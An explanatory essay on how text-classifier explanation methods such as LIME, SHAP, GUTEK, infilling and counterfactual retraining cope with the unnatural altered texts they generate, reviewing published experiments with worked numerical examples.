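If a prediction stays the same after the text is altered, the remaining words may contain real evidence for it, or the classifier may give a confident answer to almost any text. In the first case, its outputs on altered text help explain how it uses words, but in the second they may be an arbitrary default. Neither the number of unchanged predictions nor the classifier's confidence can distinguish the two cases. A better check would be whether its outputs on shuffled reviews are calibrated.

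A classifier's accuracy on shuffled text also has limited relevance to its accuracy on text with words deleted. The imaginary classifier that mislabels any text without a verb would be perfect on shuffled reviews if it only checked whether a verb was present, because shuffling removes no words. It would still fail on "The food nice". The shuffling results suggest that many BERT classifiers depended little on word order in these tasks. This is mildly encouraging for LIME, whose surrogate also ignores word order, but it doesn't show that those classifiers handle missing words well.

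Pham and colleagues used LIME to compute word importance for 100 examples per task, before and after shuffling the words. The average size of LIME's coefficients fell by 0.036 for the grammar task and by 0.019 for RTE, but changed by only 0.008 for the other four tasks. They conclude that a word contributes nearly the same amount whatever surrounds it in those four tasks.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Pham and colleagues chose examples that the classifier had labelled correctly in all five of their random shuffles, which favours examples where order hardly matters. The average coefficient size could also stay the same while importance moved from one word to another. LIME computed both sets of coefficients by deleting words, so both sets could contain the same error if the classifier reacts oddly to missing words.

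### Trends across classifiers

Natural shifts are usually less damaging. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT-based sentiment classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that category that are right. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews scored 96.9 on new Yelp reviews, 88.6 on long film reviews and 86.8 on single sentences from film reviews. Across all 12 combinations of training source and new source, the score fell by 0.1 to 10.7 points, and by about six on average.

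Such losses are often predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and measured each model's accuracy on data from its training source and from a new source. The two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a suitable scale. When the new source was a second collection of photographs with the same categories, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. Old methods and modern networks mostly fell on the same line, and more training data moved a model along it. The pattern is not limited to images, since Miller and colleagues mention similar trends in earlier tests that used new questions for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

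They also give a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. There are two categories, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves their centres in a random direction. With many features, a linear classifier then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on old data should have 87.5% on new data, and one with 80% should have 72%. The domain adaptation bounds could only limit how far the accuracies might differ, whereas this formula predicts the difference. But it requires that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the classifier and that the shape of the clouds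 stays the same.

The trend can fail when the second condition isn't met. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the test images, the trend line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models. It accounted for 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images. Random word deletion seems more like the independent noise, since it ignores which words belong together. This is only an analogy, though, so these percentages can't be applied to text.

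Another exception came from images of breast tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy on tissue from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Similarly, the 100 BERT runs had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI but differed widely in accuracy on swapped sentences.

The usual positive trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and added wrong labels to the training data. Among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The trend was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks had not completely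 memorised the noisy labels.

To memorise a wrong label, a linear classifier, for example, has to put small weights on features irrelevant to the task. Suppose it has 100 of these weights, each −0.01, and the features usually cancel out. An example with a score of 0.8 is then safely positive. If the new source raises each irrelevant feature by 1, the score drops by 1 to −0.2 and the prediction becomes wrong. More training data bring more wrong labels to memorise, so in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data.

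Text datasets contain wrong labels too. McCoy and colleagues considered some of the 526 MNLI pairs that all their runs got wrong to be arguably mislabelled. But Sanyal and colleagues tested only images and artificial data, and their theory covers shifts that change only irrelevant features. Deleting words from a review also removes relevant evidence, so their result is a reason for caution about trends, but it does not show how a classifier will behave on LIME's altered texts.

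Even if a precise line related classifiers' accuracy on original texts to their accuracy on texts with deleted words, it could have any slope, and a line measured on reviews from new websites would not reveal that slope. To find it, developers would have to measure several classifiers on labelled altered texts, and with those labels they could directly test the classifier they want to explain.

### Explanation scores in a new domain

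Chrysostomou and Aletras were mainly interested in what happens to explanations when the texts come from a new domain. They expected the scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency to fall together with the classifier's performance. Often the scores rose instead. They tested five methods that score words from a network's internal workings, not LIME or SHAP, but the scores themselves come from masking words and rerunning the classifier, so the same doubts about altered text apply. (They reversed and rescaled the sufficiency score, so that higher is better for both.)

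For the Yelp classifier, an explanation method called DeepLift had a comprehensiveness score of 0.16 on Yelp reviews, 0.21 on film-review sentences and 0.23 on long film reviews. A random ranking of the words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's advantage over the random ranking was 0.04 in all three cases, so its higher scores on the unfamiliar film reviews did not come from better explanations.

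The sufficiency score of the best of the five methods, which combines attention weights with gradients, rose from 0.32 on Yelp reviews to 0.45 on film-review sentences. The random ranking's score rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's advantage shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend judging an explanation by how far its score exceeds that of a random one.

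Some increases remain after comparison with the random baseline, and these are the ones that deserve attention. For a classifier trained on film-review sentences, the same method's advantage over the baseline in comprehensiveness grew from 0.20 to 0.31 on long film reviews.

Part of the increase may come from the rescaling. Chrysostomou and Aletras divide each comprehensiveness score by the fall in output when the whole text is blanked out. If masking a few words lowers the output by 0.1 and blanking everything lowers it by 0.4, the score is 0.25. If the classifier is less confident, so that blanking everything lowers the output by only 0.3, the same fall of 0.1 gives a score of 0.33. Less confident predictions on unfamiliar text could therefore raise the scores of all rankings, good or bad. Classifiers may also be more sensitive to missing words in unfamiliar text. Either way, the response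 to masking depends on the domain, so explanation scores cannot be compared across domains without a baseline.

Some work has followed this advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still scores explanations by keeping or omitting the top-ranked words and counting changed predictions, but it compares the results with those for the same number of randomly chosen words.

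### Language models used as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier, many developers now prompt a large language model for the category, and possibly for a written explanation too. Such a model has no labelled training set for the task, so it is unclear which texts count as in-distribution for it. The trends measured on specially trained classifiers may also not carry over. When Miller and colleagues used image models on a new task without training them for it, the results fell on a different line from the usual one relating in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

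*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that tests based on altered inputs are unreliable for large language models. It focuses on tests of the explanations that models write about themselves, but these tests, like LIME, remove words and check whether the answer changes. It is a position paper that draws on studies by others, so its claims indicate what can go wrong but not how often.

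One of their concerns is that a model may refuse to answer when the input looks unnatural. LIME's regression needs a number for every altered text, and a refusal does not provide one. Suppose a model rates versions of "The food was nice" as before, giving 1 if "nice" is present and 0.5 otherwise, but refuses to judge any version with fewer than two words. Five of the 16 versions then have no rating. If the developer records refusals as 0, "nice" gets a coefficient of 0.625 instead of 0.5, and each of the other words gets 0.25 instead of 0, because keeping any word makes a refusal less likely. Leaving out the five versions gives the correct coefficients, but only because the regression fits the remaining 11 exactly. With a real model, leaving out refusals would leave an explanation based mostly on longer texts.

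Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that a model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. For instance, it may keep predicting a sentiment after all the words that express one have been removed. If the model was trained on many other reviews of a film, the film's title could be enough for it to predict a sentiment, and LIME would then give the opinion words little weight.

Whether this is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If the model would have given the same answer without the opinion words, they were unnecessary, and an explanation that marks them as unnecessary is correct. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to the missing words. But the model may have used those words when they were present and relied on its memory only when they were missing.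 This is the same redundancy problem as with "superb" and "wonderful", but here the second source of evidence is the model's memory, which deleting words from the text cannot remove.

The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions, and small changes such as a missing comma can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues' point that a changed output has an unambiguous cause depends on the same input always giving the same result. Random variation should mostly average out over LIME's 5,000 altered texts, but this requires 5,000 queries to a very large model. Leave-one-out compares just two outputs for each word, so a chance difference could easily look like the effect of the word.

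## Changing the alterations or retraining the classifier

Developers can reduce the difference between altered texts and training texts by altering texts in ways that keep them more natural or by training the classifier on altered texts. Retraining, unlike changing the alterations, produces a different classifier, which may not be the one somebody wanted to explain.

### Deleting whole sentences

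Rychener and colleagues change the alterations. Their method, GUTEK, works in three steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences.
2. It makes altered texts by deleting sentences, starting with the versions that lack one sentence and then moving on to those that lack two or more.
3. It fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs, with one coefficient per sentence. All altered texts count equally, because the sample already favours small changes.

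Using whole sentences solves the problem for the imaginary classifier that needs a verb, as long as every sentence has one. But GUTEK scores "The food was nice" as a whole and cannot single out "nice". Rychener and colleagues see some benefit in scoring whole sentences. For one negative film review, LIME picked out the word "worst", while GUTEK picked out a sentence that also showed that the villain was the worst part. They suggest that words may be the better unit for tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend on each other.

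GUTEK reduces the shift but doesn't remove it, because a detector can still find traces of a missing sentence. The classifier is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate on the shortened texts, and the case for the method depends on its results on a benchmark that Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) introduced in *QUACKIE*. In this benchmark, the classifier decides whether a passage answers a fixed question, and the right explanation is supposed to be the sentence with the answer. The benchmark uses only passages that contain an answer and that the classifier judged correctly.

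The two classifiers are a RoBERTa model trained directly on this decision and an ALBERT model trained to find answers. The table gives the overlap between the sentence a method selects and the answer sentence on Wikipedia passages. For a method that selects one sentence, this is the percentage of passages where it selects the answer sentence. LIME and SHAP score words, so their figures use the sum of the word scores in each sentence.

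| Method | Altered texts per explanation | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| SHAP | 100 | 54.85 | 65.92 |
| Gradients | none | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random choice | none | 24.64 | 25.38 |

GUTEK found the answer sentence more than twice as often as LIME did with the same number of altered texts, and LIME still did much worse with ten times as many. Rychener and colleagues suggest that GUTEK benefits from a smaller distribution shift and from having fewer possible texts to explore, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. An average passage has about 34 possible versions when whole sentences are deleted and about 10⁴¹ when individual words are. With ten altered texts, LIME has only ten outputs from which to estimate a coefficient for every distinct word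 in the passage, so it would do badly even if the classifier were perfectly accurate on texts with missing words.

Rychener and colleagues did not benchmark LIME at its default of 5,000 altered texts because they expected this to take close to 200 days on a single graphics processor. They report that GUTEK also beat LIME on a random subset of the passages when LIME used 1,000 altered texts. A shortage of samples is therefore less likely to be the whole reason LIME did worse, although 1,000 is only a fifth of the default.

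A cleaner test would be to divide the words of a five-sentence passage at random into five scattered groups and delete whole groups instead of whole sentences. This would also produce 32 versions, but most would be broken text. If this method scored each group about as reliably as GUTEK scores each sentence, the smaller search space would explain GUTEK's success. If it did much worse, GUTEK's success would also depend on the text being natural.

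The benchmark also defines the right answer as a sentence, which is the unit GUTEK uses. Rychener and colleagues checked that the answer sentence mattered by deleting it, which lowered the output by an average of 0.62 for the RoBERTa classifier and 0.70 for the other model. Deleting everything else lowered it by only 0.03 and 0.04. The check is sensible, but GUTEK measures almost the same thing, so one would expect the two to agree.

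The check also raises a doubt about the ground truth. The paper notes that the RoBERTa classifier's output changed either by 1 or not at all, so an average fall of 0.62 means that in roughly 38% of the passages, the classifier still judged the question answerable without the answer. The answer sentence may not have been the reason for those predictions, yet a method scores points for naming it.

The gradient method in the table calculates how much a tiny change in each word's embedding would change the output. It deletes nothing, yet it scored slightly higher than GUTEK on the question-answering model. It did clearly worse on the RoBERTa classifier, perhaps because outputs so close to 0 or 1 hardly respond to tiny changes. So a method can do well on this benchmark without running the classifier on any altered text, and a high score is little evidence that the classifier is accurate on such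 text.

Using only ten altered texts also limits the regression. If a passage has ten sentences, the altered texts are the ten versions that each lack one sentence, so the regression ranks sentences as leave-one-out would and also misses redundant evidence. In longer passages, some sentences are never deleted. This may be why more samples helped on Reddit posts, which average almost nine sentences. With 100 altered texts instead of 10, GUTEK's score for the RoBERTa classifier rose from 71.62 to 80.62 on Reddit posts, but by only about three points on Wikipedia.

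### Fewer pieces or more natural text

Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit of using sentences comes from having fewer pieces. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared SHAP explanations by word and by sentence. It used film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, with four classifiers for each.

They first trained each classifier twice from different starting parameters and compared the top quarter of the features in the two explanations. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The typical overlap was higher for sentences in eight of the 12 combinations, but lower in all four with Wikipedia articles. Explanations have been criticised for depending too much on the random seed, and on that point the result mildly favours sentences.

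Another test compared a trained classifier with a copy that had some of its weights randomised. A good explanation should change between the two, so a lower overlap is better. Explanations made of sentences overlapped less than those made of words in ten of the 12 combinations, but chance alone could produce this result. Two random quarters of a long list of words have an expected overlap of about (1/16) / (7/16) = 1/7, or 14%. In a text with eight sentences, two random pairs of sentences share no sentence more than half of the time, so the median overlap is zero. Sentences would therefore appear 14 percentage points better even if both kinds of explanation were random, and in most combinations the difference was not much larger.

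The clearest result came from running SHAP ten times on the same classifier and text. The top features were more stable for sentences in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 67 points. But Zafar and colleagues allowed 2d + 2,048 altered texts for a text with d features. A text of eleven sentences has only 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions, so SHAP can test them all instead of sampling at random.

These gains can't come from more natural text, because Zafar and colleagues replaced every removed word with a placeholder for unknown words instead of shortening the texts. A missing sentence therefore became a long row of placeholders, which a real review is unlikely to contain. Sentences had advantages even then, so GUTEK's results may not be due to a smaller distribution shift.

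They also asked people to label film reviews with the help of the explanations. People were right 80% of the time with highlighted words and 84% with highlighted sentences, but 87% with no highlights.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

Infilling makes more natural texts without giving up explanations of single words. Instead of leaving a gap, it inserts words that a language model proposes. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide one word at a time, have BERT estimate how likely each possible word is in that position, and average the classifier's outputs:

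average output = sum over words w of p(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w in the gap).

One method averages the classifier's outputs over possible replacements for a word. The word's importance is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average, where the log-odds of p are log₂(p / (1 − p)). To save time, the method ignores replacements with a likelihood below 0.00001. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposed a similar method that samples likely replacements from a language model.

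Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with an empty placeholder lowered the output to 0.890. This is a fall of 2.5 in log-odds, a large drop for a comma. BERT's suggested replacements included "a", with a likelihood of 0.009 and an output of 0.977, and "not", with a likelihood of 0.002 and an output of 0.457. If the comma accounts for the remaining likelihood, the average output, weighted by likelihood, is 0.978 and the comma's importance falls to about 0.07.

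With a perfect language model, infilling would achieve what deletion cannot. Take a random natural text and hide one word. The rest of the text occurs with probability P(rest), and the model fills the gap with w with probability P(w | rest). The filled text therefore has probability

P(rest) × P(w | rest) = P(rest and w),

which is exactly its probability as a natural text. The altered texts are then in-distribution in the strictest sense, and the classifier is as accurate on them as on natural text. The same holds for several hidden words if the model fills them jointly and the choice of positions does not depend on the words. The average output also satisfies the consistency condition from *Explaining by Removing*.

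The guarantee weakens gradually as the language model gets worse. If the model's proposals are at an average total variation distance of 0.1 from the true ones, the pooled altered texts are at most 0.1 from natural text, so a classifier with an error of 5% on natural text has an error of at most 15% on them. Nobody knows this distance for BERT and a given collection of reviews, and it presumably grows with the number of gaps. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for the filled texts, since the model can easily replace "not" with "very" and so change the correct label. It covers the pooled texts but not the neighbourhood of a single review.

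### Tests that favour their own alteration

Kim and colleagues tested infilling by replacing the most important words in a sentence, up to a fifth of all words, and recording how fast the output fell. They used BERT's proposals as replacements to avoid broken text. A smaller area under the output curve is better because it means the output fell faster. On 700 film-review sentences, the average area was 0.497 for infilling, against 0.528 and 0.517 for two kinds of placeholder.

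In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) suspected that this test favoured infilling, because the test and infilling both used BERT to replace words. They repeated the test with and without BERT, and added a method that Kim and colleagues had left out, which simply deletes one word at a time. The figures are again areas, so lower is better.

| Task | What the test does to important words | Infilling | Plain deletion |
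|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method won the test that used its own alteration. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias when they delete words.

Pham and colleagues therefore turned to other tests, including Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR deletes the highest-ranked words from every training and test text, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the deleted words carried much of the information about the label, the new classifier should do badly. With 10% of the words gone, the new classifiers scored 74.59% when plain deletion had chosen the words and 76.22% when infilling had chosen them, a small but statistically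 significant advantage for plain deletion. There was no significant difference with 20% or 30% gone, or when BERT filled the gaps. Plain deletion's rankings also agreed better with the words that people had marked as important.

They give two reasons why infilling did not help. Deleting one word hardly reduces a classifier's accuracy, so there is little damage to repair. And infilling gives almost no importance to a word that BERT can guess. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979. If p is the likelihood of the original word, f the original output and g the average output over the other words, the output falls by

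f − [p × f + (1 − p) × g] = (1 − p) × (f − g),

which can't exceed 1 − p. For "stepping" this is about 0.02, whatever the classifier does with the word. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final weights three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero.

They call this unfaithful, which is right if the explanation should describe the classifier's function on all inputs. If it should describe the function only on natural text, the answer is less clear. If "stone" rarely appears in such a sentence without "stepping" before it, a reader who sees the rest learns almost nothing more from "stepping", so an importance near zero is correct. The same disagreement exists over interventional and observational Shapley values. Better language models will not resolve it, and they will give low importance to more words because they can guess more of them.

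The results were different for LIME, which removes about half the words. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill all the gaps in LIME's altered texts, using only the most likely word for each gap. This consistently improved LIME's explanations on the ROAR tests, but not their agreement with human markings. The contrast makes sense if broken text does little harm when one word is missing but much more when half are. It is probably the best evidence for Rychener and colleagues' worry about LIME. But ROAR measures how informative the chosen words are to newly trained classifiers, so it doesn't show directly that the explanations describe the original classifier better.

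Always choosing the most likely word also loses the guarantee, which requires sampling words in proportion to their probability. The resulting texts are too typical. LIME-LLM departs from natural text in another way, because half of its texts are meant to have a different label.

Fluent text is not always informative. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods for finding a small change to a text that reverses a BERT classifier's prediction. The methods based on large language models produced the most natural texts but often failed to reverse the prediction, while older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals usually succeeded. This task differs from LIME's, but any explanation needs alterations that change the classifier's output.

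### Giving natural-looking texts more weight

Another option, proposed by Luyu Qiu and colleagues in 2021, is to keep LIME's altered texts but give the strangest ones less influence. According to Hase and colleagues' summary, the method weights altered inputs by how close they are to real ones.

The verb classifier, whose explanation attributed the prediction entirely to "was" and not to "nice", shows how far this can help. Suppose a detector recognises texts without a verb and gives them a tenth of the weight of the others.

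| Weight of texts without a verb | Coefficient of "was" | Coefficient of "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The coefficient of "nice" moves towards 0.5, its correct value for natural text. The coefficient of "was" does not change, however small the weight becomes, because estimating it requires comparing texts with and without the verb. At a weight of exactly zero, every remaining text contains "was", so the regression cannot determine its coefficient. Weighting can therefore improve a word's score only if deleting the word leaves the sentence grammatical.

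Weighting the altered texts by how natural they look also wastes most of the sample. If only 50 of LIME's 5,000 altered texts look natural and each of the others gets a thousandth of the weight of a natural one, the regression is about as precise as one with 60 equally weighted texts. The weights also depend on a detector, which may fail to flag the very texts that the classifier handles badly.

### Training on altered copies

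Hase and colleagues retrain the classifier instead. They first measured how much different ways of removing words hurt ordinary classifiers. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, and on SST-2, the collection of film reviews. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) from each text and compared the predictions with the original labels. They removed the same share of tokens in five ways:

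- cutting them out, as LIME does
- replacing them with BERT's "MASK" placeholder
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- hiding them from the network's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, while leaving the other words in their places
- infilling, with the average taken over ten samples from a language model.

The placeholder and the attention method did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. Using zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the placeholder for BERT on film reviews, and removing tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention method for RoBERTa on the same task. LIME's standard way of deleting words is therefore not the least disruptive to the classifier.

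Infilling was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, although its texts should look the most natural. This may be because the new words change the correct label. If infilling changes "The food was not good" to "The food was very good", a classifier that correctly predicts "positive" is marked wrong because the original label is negative.

The set-up may also have exaggerated the gap. According to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*, the accuracy figures for the other four methods come from a majority vote over ten random deletions per text, while the figure for infilling, which is very slow, comes from only one. If a classifier has a 70% chance of being right about each of ten altered versions, independently, a majority vote between two labels is right about 90% of the time. Versions of the same text are not independent,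 so the real benefit of voting must be smaller, but it could account for some of the ten points.

In either case, the result casts doubt on using accuracy on inherited labels to judge how natural altered texts are. By that measure, fluent sentences from a language model would be less natural than sentences full of placeholders.

Hase and colleagues then trained new BERT classifiers on SNLI, adding a copy of each training text that kept its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They call this counterfactual training and used it with every removal method except infilling, which was too slow. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

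For explanations, they trained classifiers this way on six datasets, using the attention method. The table compares the accuracy of the best of ten runs on whole texts (in percent) and LIME's average comprehensiveness (multiplied by 100).

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, retrained | LIME's comprehensiveness, ordinary | LIME's comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.84 | 85.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
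| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 74.16 | 73.76 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.66 | 89.72 | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.81 | 57.35 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.89 | 92.43 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 | 67.76 | 39.75 | 28.57 |

Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but comprehensiveness fell much more, in every dataset. Hase and colleagues interpret this as evidence that broken text had inflated the scores, since a classifier that has never seen such text is easier to push towards an output of 0 or 1. Alternatively, the retrained classifiers may have learned to use whatever words remain, so that they actually depend less on any particular ones. Both explanations may be true. If the first is, part of LIME's good score on ordinary classifiers came from how they reacted to missing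 words, not from the importance of the words LIME chose.

### Why the original label works in training

It may seem wrong to train a classifier to call "The food was" positive in one case and negative in another. But training with inherited labels has a sensible result, for a reason that the supplement explains in words and a short calculation confirms. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the log loss, which is −log f for a positive text and −log(1 − f) for a negative one, where f is the output for "positive". If a share q of the reviews that leave a certain fragment are positive, the average loss on that fragment is

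−q × log f − (1 − q) × log(1 − f).

The average loss is smallest when f = q. If 60% of the reviews that reduce to "The food was" are positive, an output of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while an output of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. Training therefore moves the classifier's output towards 0.6, even though each review is labelled either positive or negative. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the classifier will output the probability of each label given the remaining words. Of the possible labelling rules, this one suits explanations best.

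The argument holds only if the deletions don't depend on what the words are, and it works best if a placeholder marks each gap. Without placeholders, deleting "not" from "The food was not good" leaves "The food was good", so the same sentence can appear in the training data as both a natural positive review and an altered negative one. If there are 1,000 natural copies and 50 altered ones, the best output is about 0.95 instead of 1, so the training slightly distorts the classifier's prediction for an ordinary review.

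Retraining is also the most direct way to make the altered texts in-distribution. The fragments then come from the same source as part of the training data, so developers can estimate accuracy on them from held-out fragments, as they do for whole texts. Accuracy may still be low, since a fragment may contain too little evidence for anyone to classify it reliably.

### Where the retrained classifier falls short

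The retrained classifier is a different model. The verb classifier, for example, would be trained on many copies such as "The food nice" with a positive label and would probably stop treating them as negative. LIME would then give "nice" an appropriate weight. But if the company keeps using the old classifier, a customer who writes "Food nice" still gets the wrong prediction, and the new explanation doesn't show why. Retraining works for developers who are willing to use the retrained classifier. It can't explain decisions that an existing classifier has already made, because two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy may follow different rules.

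The training also covers only certain deletion rates. The copies in Hase and colleagues' experiments had lost at least half of their tokens, while LIME gives the most weight to texts that have lost only a few. A classifier trained on whole texts and on texts missing most of their tokens will probably stay accurate when only a few are missing, but the calculation above doesn't guarantee it. Adding copies at all deletion rates to the training data would be an easy improvement.

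Deletions found by a targeted search are harder to cover through retraining. Besides LIME, Hase and colleagues tested methods that search directly for the words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The most successful method starts from ten random selections, repeatedly swaps a selected word for an unselected one, and keeps each change that improves the score. With the same limit of 1,000 queries, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.78 on ordinary BoolQ classifiers and 47.80 on retrained ones, well above LIME in both cases.

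Such a search doesn't delete words at random, so the fragments it finds can have different label probabilities from those in training. Suppose that when random deletion produces "The food was", the original review is positive 60% of the time, but a search tends to produce the same fragment by removing the complaints from negative reviews. If 90% of the fragments found by the search come from negative reviews, an output of 0.6 for "positive" is far too high for them. Feng and colleagues' failure with randomly shortened training texts is consistent with this, because input reduction is also a search.

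One could train the classifier on the fragments that the search itself finds. Hase and colleagues tried this to a limited extent, for instance in only the last round of training. Finding an explanation for each training text can require up to 1,000 times as many queries, and the explanations change whenever the classifier does. According to the supplement, the resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that this training made the classifiers less robust than training on random copies did.

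Hase and colleagues also concede that retraining may not remove the influence of the random seed, their main complaint about altered text. Higher accuracy on fragments is only indirect evidence that it does. Comparing the outputs of the ten retrained classifiers on the same fragments would be more direct.

### Retraining only for the test

Some researchers leave the original classifier alone and train another one just to judge explanations. ROAR trains a new classifier for each explanation method and each share of deleted words. It can compare methods over a whole dataset, but it cannot show whether the explanation of one particular prediction is right. Its results also depend on how much information about the label remains after the words are deleted. If "superb" and "wonderful" usually occur together, and the original classifier uses only "superb", an explanation that correctly picks "superb"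 may score badly, because the new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" instead.

Another weakness of ROAR, which random deletion avoids, is that the positions of the removed words can reveal the label. For example, an explanation method might always pick the first word of a text when the prediction is positive and the last word when it is negative. If placeholders mark the gaps, the new classifier can infer the label from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high regardless of the remaining words.

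EVAL-X, by Neil Jethani and colleagues (2021), trains one separate model on altered inputs and uses it to score explanations. Because the training covers altered inputs in general, the model doesn't need retraining for each explanation method. But Hase and colleagues object that the scores come from a different model, so they may not reflect how the original classifier works. If the original classifier relies on "Posting" and the EVAL-X model relies on words about religion, a correct explanation of the original will get a low score.

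Counterfactual training avoids this mismatch by using the same classifier to make predictions and to test explanations of them. Hase and colleagues note that Keyon Vafa and colleagues independently arrived at an equivalent method in 2021. Andreas Madsen and colleagues later built masking into the training of classifiers for the same purpose in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. All of these methods need access to the training process, so they cannot be used by someone who can only send texts to a classifier and read the outputs. LIME and SHAP were meant for that situation, where the practical choices are to delete larger units of text, fill the gaps or reweight the sample.
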